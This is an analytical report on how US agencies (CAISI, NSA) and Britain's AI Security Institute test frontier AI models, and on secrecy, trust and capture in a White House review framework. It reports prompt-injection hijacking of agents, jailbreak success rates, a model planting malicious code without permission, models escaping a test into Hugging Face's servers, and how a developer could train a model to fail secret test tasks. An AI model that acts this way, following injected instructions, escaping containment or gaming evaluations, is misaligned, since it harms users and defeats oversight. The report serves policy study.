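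In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were about weapons. In real traffic, almost everyone who asks about nuclear matters has a harmless reason. When Anthropic began using the classifier on actual conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

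These scores come from Anthropic and measure the classifier, not how much Claude knew about weapons. Still, the project shows that the secret part of a test can be small. The NNSA needed its secrets to question the model and write the list of signs, but Anthropic's engineers built the safeguard without seeing them. CAISI could work similarly with cleared specialists on chemical or biological weapons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with agencies such as the Energy and Homeland Security Departments.

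### What CAISI's tests found

Most of the tests CAISI has published are of Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can download them without asking the developer. The White House told developers in August that the NSA's program would not cover such models, DiMolfetta reported.

| Model tested | Published | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
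| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and security | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | ExploitBench and one simulated network | 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

The first of these evaluations included tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. One tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked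 agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The V4 Pro evaluation shows why a government might want its own tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) used tests it had fixed in advance, including two whose questions were not public. In one, models had to rewrite a program in another programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44% while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

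CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method lets evaluators compare models that have not taken exactly the same tests, but a single score can hide a dangerous strength in one field if the model is weak in most others.

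CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated criminal purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

That comparison was not quite like for like. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where any filters the developer uses outside the model would not apply. This is a fair way to compare what users can get, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 privately, but it does not show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of the American models without those outside filters.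 The public cannot get these versions, so the companies must have given CAISI special access.

The Kimi K3 assessment rests on less evidence, because the model's hosting setup limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences between models on one benchmark are weak evidence that one is more capable.

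A separate British study gives some reason to trust CAISI's larger findings. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI reached the same conclusion from different tests. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with an older model, Opus 4.5. The two institutes work together, so they may share some blind spots, but each produced its own scores.

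Much less is public about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models, the work closest to what the NSA now does. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of a company announcement, credits outside evaluators from the CAISI partnership with helping OpenAI find and fix security flaws in its agents. CAISI has not published comparable reports of its own, and in June 2026 the administration reportedly stopped it temporarily from publishing assessments.

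### Britain's civilian institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a civilian body can test for security risks. It has more than 100 technical staff and reports that it tests leading models before and after release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking problems. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

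The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterward. The model took less than 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Today reported that a human expert might have needed 12 hours. The second network that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved in May was Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and that no model had completed the network before.

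More recent tests have looked at whether models misbehave without being asked. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planted malicious code without permission in software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a study of whether AI agents could rebuild specialized biological software from a scientific paper. If they can, restricting access to the original software will offer less protection.

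The institute also helps companies fix what it finds. The New York Times reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and that they share such results with the developer. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

But UK AISI has ties to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer, and some of its staff came from the intelligence agencies. When the government renamed the institute in 2025 and gave it a stronger security focus, it said the work would draw on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The government also set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, as Electronic Specifier reported. The institute and the cyber center now publish joint advice on defending against AI-assisted attacks.

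Britain's experience therefore shows that a civilian tester can draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge, but not that it could manage without that knowledge. NIST once depended on the NSA because it had too few cryptographers to judge the agency's advice. UK AISI is better placed because its research leaders, who came from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, can judge the AI side of the work themselves.

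The institute still has important limits. The New York Times reported that it keeps much of its research private and that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold the details of training. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's prerelease testing, although the institute had tested its predecessor. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident with the real software developer.

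Germany plans to share the work between the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The information security office grew out of the foreign intelligence service's code-making office but has been separate from the service since 1991, so Germany would get security specialists without putting a spy agency in charge. There are no public test results yet by which to judge the arrangement. In June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in AI safety and security.

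### Money, pay and access

CAISI and UK AISI are both in civilian departments, and neither can order a company to do anything, so differences between their records must have other causes.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff |
| Top pay for most technical staff | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
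| Flaws credited in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The last row comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which looked at these models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. System cards are an imperfect measure of a tester's work, because the company decides what to include and might leave out a flaw that an agency considers secret. Still, both institutes had agreements with both companies, and the companies credited only the British one in the cards.

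Money is the most obvious explanation. CAISI's $15 million is its $10 million budget from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Mythos Preview came out. FedScoop reported that in late June, as a House committee worked on a bill about the center, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising its funding to $100 million, then withdrew the idea because nobody could yet say exactly how much it would need.

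Pay is a limited explanation for the differences between the two institutes, because most staff at both can earn about the same maximum. The American government can pay some senior scientists more. Low pay makes it hard for either institute to compete for staff with AI companies, some of which offer packages worth millions of dollars. The NSA also pays government salaries, so moving CAISI's work there would not solve the problem.

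CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna complained about the turnover in an August letter posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). At the time, the director of NIST was running the center temporarily. UK AISI also has an interim director, but its chief technology officer has been there since 2024 and advises the prime minister on AI.

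Access to models depends on companies and politics at least as much as on whether the agency is civilian. CISA, which defends civilian government networks, still did not have Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to IFP. But parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to a model, Mythos 5, in June, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw it.

An agency's place in government mainly affects which secrets its staff can see. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, called the NSA's cyber expertise "critical" and asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Moving CAISI's testers into the NSA would give them easier access to intelligence about foreign hackers, but not to the Energy Department's nuclear data.

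It would also make some people harder to hire. NSA employees must have American citizenship and a security clearance, and many leading AI researchers have neither. UK AISI can hire more freely. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, heads its team that broke through OpenAI's safeguards in six hours.

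## How does the choice of agency affect trust in the results?

A civilian agency can earn trust more easily than a security agency because it can show outsiders how it tests and what it finds, but only while its superiors let it publish. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop releasing reports on AI models, and in August the White House refused to publish the rules of its new testing program. Hardly anyone has measured how much people trust either kind of agency to test AI, so most of the evidence comes from what companies and governments have said and done.

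### Whose trust matters

Developers need to know that a tester will guard an unreleased model and the trade secrets that come with it. Several federal officials have questioned early government access because foreign spies might target the models, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Developers may also worry that the NSA could use a model in its own hacking, or that CAISI could publish an embarrassing score.

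Outside researchers need methods they can check. A university with enough computing power could repeat CAISI's ExploitBench test of GLM-5.2, because both the model and the test are public, but it could not repeat the NSA's classified test.

Congress and the public need to know the reasons for an agency's decisions. If officials delay a model for a month, a senator will want to know what danger they saw, who decided and by what standard.

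Foreign governments and buyers need assurance that a test is not a cover for spying or for gaining a trade advantage. A German hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model would ignore an American test report if it thought the Commerce Department had written the report to sell American software.

These needs conflict. A developer would usually want a report to omit weaknesses in its safeguards, but its customers would want to read about them.

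### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

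Gold wrote in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August article for CNN, that the restrictions went beyond reports. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Gold's sources said CAISI had deleted its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because the White House had said the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign.

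Fear of misuse is a weak reason for stopping all the reports. Most covered Chinese models that attackers could already download, and the reports contained scores, not working attacks. CAISI could have removed any dangerous details. Officials may also have wanted to avoid a public score from CAISI that contradicted the NSA's classified verdict on the same model, but nobody has confirmed that.

Senator Ted Budd objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office released the letter four days later under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

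CAISI was publishing again within three weeks of the letter, though it is unclear whether Budd's request played a part. CAISI (2026) released its report on GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after finishing the assessment. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes two guides to good practice and a later assessment of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. One guide covers how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. The other, a draft open for public comment until February 22, 2027, covers how to measure what a model adds to what people could do without it.

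None of these reports is devoted to an American model, and that gap began before the halt. The center's list shows no such report since December 2024, when the center, under its original name, published a joint test with UK AISI of OpenAI's o1.

Reports on Chinese models do include American models for comparison. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI thus published a measurement of Mythos's hacking ability five weeks after officials stopped the reports over fears about models such as Mythos. In the written findings of the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI gave only averages for the strongest American models and did not name them.

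### The framework that only companies have seen

Executive Order 14409 keeps the cyber benchmark and its threshold secret but does not classify the voluntary framework, so many people outside the government expected to read it.

On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show the details only to companies taking part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that having unclassified material "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

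Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it exempts open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Nolan also reported that the government wants models that are nearly ready for release, and that they must stay in high-security environments that log who uses them. If the leaks are accurate, the framework gives large developers much of the protection they need.

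Smaller developers have less reason to be satisfied. An exemption for open models spares their makers some work, but customers might prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly argues that the secrecy itself favors the big companies that have read the rules. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a customer switched models because of the framework.

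The choice of "trusted partners," the organizations that get a covered model early, may matter more. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organizations had such access by early August and that the government had not published any criteria for choosing them. If one bank got a new model a month before its competitor, the competitor would have no way to find out why it was left out or how to apply.

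Even the program's scope is uncertain. PBS reported that when Trump signed the order, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." By late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all models. These positions may be compatible, since the NSA could have access to a model without overseeing its release, but only someone who has seen the framework could check.

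On September 9 a group of 28 organizations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but warned that the administration would lose the public's trust if it kept the framework secret.

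### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7 it sent requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the same kind of information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs.

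The group sued on September 1, after receiving no records. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group distrusted the administration's promises partly because officials had retaliated against AI companies before. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish their search by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with a list justifying anything they withheld.

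Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the usual pace of such cases would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the request. It also contrasted the government's secrecy with the disclosures that followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two outside research groups published their own analysis. Researchers trying to prevent another escape could read these reports but could not find out whether the government checks for the same behavior in its review.

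The government first responded quickly with 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly," Marcus (2026) reported on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

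The refusal came in a letter of October 30, written on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would not release any part of them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations and legal advice.
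- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, discusses the government's legal authority. The government cited the privacy of its deliberations and legal advice here too.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality.

The stated reason for keeping the names of the government's trusted partners secret is that they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If developers submitted those lists, an organization that does not already buy from a leading AI company probably has a poor chance of early access.

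The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what officials said in August. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but the White House official's remark to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may have classified a passage about the threshold from the start. In the second case, the law would normally require the government to release whatever it could separate from the secret passage. According to the letter, the government could not separate anything.

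Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. Until a judge rules, the claims are only the government's explanation for withholding the seven pages.

### What has to stay secret

A published threshold can help a developer avoid review. Suppose the NSA reviews any model that scores 70 or higher on its test. A developer who wants to score 69 could make the model worse at hacking, which would make the public safer. Or it could train the model to fail the test's particular tasks without reducing its real ability. To do that, it would need to see the tasks or to submit many versions and learn each one's score. Keeping the tasks secret is therefore more important than keeping the threshold secret, though a foreign intelligence service could learn from the threshold what level of attack worries the American government.

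Public thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. Several laws and bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations. De Mooy points out that a company can plan its training to stay below the threshold, or use cheap extra training to add abilities afterward.

De Mooy suggests following the model of export controls, in which the government publishes thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, that tell companies when they need a review, but keeps its assessment methods secret. But public thresholds help companies only if the rules for products above them are also clear, and in the 1990s makers of stronger encryption products still had to guess at the NSA's criteria.

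A detailed report can also help attackers. If testers publish the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the problem. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report lists the kinds of activity that its malicious hacking requests cover, but does not print the requests. CAISI also tried 30 tricks for getting around safeguards, all of which were already public.

The table sorts the information by how much its release would help attackers or developers trying to avoid review.

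| Information | Can the government release it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, deadlines and deciding officials | Yes | They do not help an attacker, and a developer needs them to challenge a decision. |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Yes | Applicants need them. The government could still withhold some partners' names. |
| Kinds of ability that lead to review | Yes, in general terms | Developers could plan ahead without seeing the test. |
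| Yearly totals of models reviewed, time taken and outcomes | Yes | Totals reveal no methods, though in a small program they might identify a company. |
| Scores for a particular model | Usually | A delay may be necessary while the developer fixes a flaw. |
| Exact threshold | Debatable | It helps honest developers plan and dishonest ones avoid review. |
| Test tasks and working attacks | No | They would spoil the test or help attackers. |

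Based on the order's description, most of the framework should belong in the first two rows. There is a strong case for keeping the benchmark secret, but it does not justify withholding the entire framework.

### What companies, the public and foreign governments have shown

Gold reports that much of the AI industry believes CAISI should be its natural contact in government because the agency has technical expertise and existing agreements. Some of Gold's sources thought the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing, though others in the administration preferred the NSA. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI the week before news of the halt. This evidence is limited to Gold's reporting and one company's statement. Companies also have a selfish reason to prefer CAISI, since it promotes their industry and cannot regulate them.

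The developers' actions are better evidence, though not conclusive. Five leading developers trusted CAISI enough to sign voluntary testing agreements with it. Three of them later took their encryption findings to the NSA too, but perhaps out of caution after seeing the Commerce Department give Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June export order.

No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they would trust NIST or the NSA more to test AI. The 28 groups that wrote to Trump are politically varied, but they campaign on such issues and are not a sample of the public. Politicians have offered only arguments. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, told *Fortune* that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned." Budd called CAISI a trusted resource for American developers, but the evidence he gave was its partnerships with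 them.

The evidence about foreign governments is clearer. Hickok predicted that few of them would trust the NSA to certify AI. A 2018 vote gives that prediction some support. Delegates to an international standards body, remembering Dual_EC_DRBG, rejected two of the agency's ciphers. But close intelligence partners may trust the NSA more than a civilian office. In December Britain's cybersecurity agency learned about the new encryption weaknesses through classified channels, while most other countries learned about them from the NSA's public warning.

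Hickok also argues that foreign businesses will not want to depend on American models that the government can "unplug" overnight. A civilian department can cause the same fear as a security agency, since the June order that took Anthropic's models offline came from Commerce, which houses CAISI.

Britain has kept working with CAISI. British and American testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven weeks after Trump's order and updated it on August 12. No ally has published a comparable test with the NSA. The joint work is a good sign that the testers trust each other, but they were testing a Chinese model, so neither government had to publish bad news about one of its own companies.

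A skeptical buyer abroad might still suspect CAISI of helping American companies, since it reports mainly on their Chinese rivals. Budd's letter would strengthen that suspicion, because it praises the reports for supporting American leadership in AI. But the reports are fairer than this might suggest. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model. It also reproduced the Chinese developer's results on two benchmarks. The buyer can check some of this, because the model and several of the tests are public.

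## Which interests could capture the evaluator?

The AI industry, the security agencies and the White House could each steer an evaluator away from the public's interest. The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns the White House, which removed the director of the civilian testing center within days. The administration also acted against Anthropic through both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. These events depended more on who could appoint, fire and overrule officials than on whether the agency was civilian.

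### Industry capture

The classic account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. For example, a rule might be worth $50 million to five companies and cost 50 million people a dollar each. Each company gains enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign donations, but hardly anyone loses enough to write to Congress. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railroads.

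Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars were too quick to see capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, then show that policy shifted away from that interest toward the industry's and that the industry intended and worked for the shift.

The cut in the government's early access to new models, from 90 days to 30, meets only part of this standard. Industry officials lobbied for less time, but 30 days may still be long enough for testing that protects the public.

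Industry could influence CAISI in several ways. Its parent department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities," as Transformer noted. Developers give CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so one that dislikes a harsh report can withhold its next model. CAISI also needs people who have built frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies it tests. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Such people are harder to fool, but those who hope to return to industry may hesitate to offend a future employer. Even those with no such plans may see risks the way their former colleagues do, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture.

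Good evidence of industry capture would be draft findings that managers softened after a company complained, or lenient verdicts from testers whom the company later hired. Outsiders can't check for either while CAISI publishes so little about American models.

The largest developers might also want government review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that they could use the "trusted partner" system to protect their lead, since they help choose who gets the newest models. Stigler listed keeping out competitors among the main things industries want from government. To test this, researchers would need to know which applicants the government and developers turned away.

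### Capture by the security mission

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber found that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that conflict with their main mission, especially when success is hard to measure. The Forest Service, for example, could measure timber sales more easily than forest health. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict between promoting reactors and judging their safety.

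Intelligence from a hacked foreign ministry is a visible success for the NSA, but nobody notices when the agency prevents an attack on a hospital by reporting a software flaw. An NSA tester might therefore value a model for the same hacking abilities that make it dangerous, and keep secret the software flaws that testing uncovers.

The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or exploit it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, it works as follows:

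1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the Defense Department and the CIA, but also civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
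4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The rules favor disclosure in most cases, but agreements with companies or foreign governments can limit what the agencies may disclose. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had exploited the flaw behind the WannaCry worm for more than five years before it told Microsoft.

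Testing AI models could overwhelm this process. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which they had first considered in earlier years. Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. Most of those never had to go through the process, because private organizations used the model to find them. But if NSA testers found even 1% as many, the board would have about 100 extra cases to judge.

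The process also covers individual flaws, not the model that finds them. The NSA could disclose every flaw from a test and still use the model to look for new ones in foreign networks. Keeping a flaw secret has become riskier, because another developer's model may find it within months. No published rule appears to settle whether a flaw found while the NSA tests a company's model must go through the process.

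The government could send such flaws straight to GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for repairing software. But the White House's announcement of the clearinghouse did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. CAISI has no hacking operations, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw secret.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, relayed a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, when only about 40 organizations had access. Early use does not prove capture, since an agency can use a tool and still judge it fairly. The evidence would be stronger if the NSA disclosed a smaller share of flaws once it began testing models, or if its verdict kept a model from the public while the agency used it for spying. The figures needed to check this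 are secret.

The choice between a civilian and a security agency matters most for this kind of capture, because a civilian tester cannot itself exploit a flaw. But a security agency can still influence a civilian one, as the NSA did when NIST relied on it for encryption standards.

### Political capture

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that limiting a president's power to fire an agency's head is not enough to keep the agency independent. Congress also has to consider who controls its budget, what jobs its staff can take afterward, whether other agencies can block its work, and whether it can publish information that wins public support.

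CAISI has almost none of these protections. No law sets out its duties or gives its director a fixed term, and in June the White House stopped its reports. Working for a security agency would not have protected its staff from the president either. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls that year's changes in NSA leadership a politically motivated purge.

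A president who controls the release of models can reward friends as well as punish critics. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election. Nobody has shown that this happened. Signs of political capture would include different treatment of companies whose models pose similar risks, decisions made before the testers report, and stated reasons that change after the decision.

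### CAISI's directors

Collin Burns, who was CAISI's director for four days in April, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, but *The Washington Post*, as relayed by the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. A department spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

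The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a more likely explanation for Burns's removal than a general rule against hiring from AI companies. Burns would have been testing a recent employer's models, so officials could have defended the removal as a precaution against industry capture, but the department did not give that reason. Christiano also kept a senior job at CAISI despite his background at OpenAI.

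There is less evidence that politics forced Fall out. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In an August letter posted by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors and asked Commerce to justify the removals. In July Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November, according to ABC News.

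Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had asked for such tests. Officials may have ordered the change, or a small staff may have decided that hacking was more urgent.

In October the White House went further and planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters, a White House official gave coordination problems with Commerce as the reason. Better coordination is a reasonable aim, but officials who work in the White House would find it harder to publish results it dislikes.

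The power to appoint and remove explains Burns's departure better than CAISI's place in a civilian department. CAISI's small budget does not explain it.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable is for the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. On June 12, shortly after their release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner use either one. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions.

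Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But it also said US government testers had helped check Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

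One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported.

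Transformer gives a different account of CAISI's role. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to Trump, including former AI czar David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to help restore access.

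Amazon also played a part. It took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon sells its own AI models, so this could look like an attempt to use the government against a rival. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose. Kessler denied that a phone call was behind the decision.

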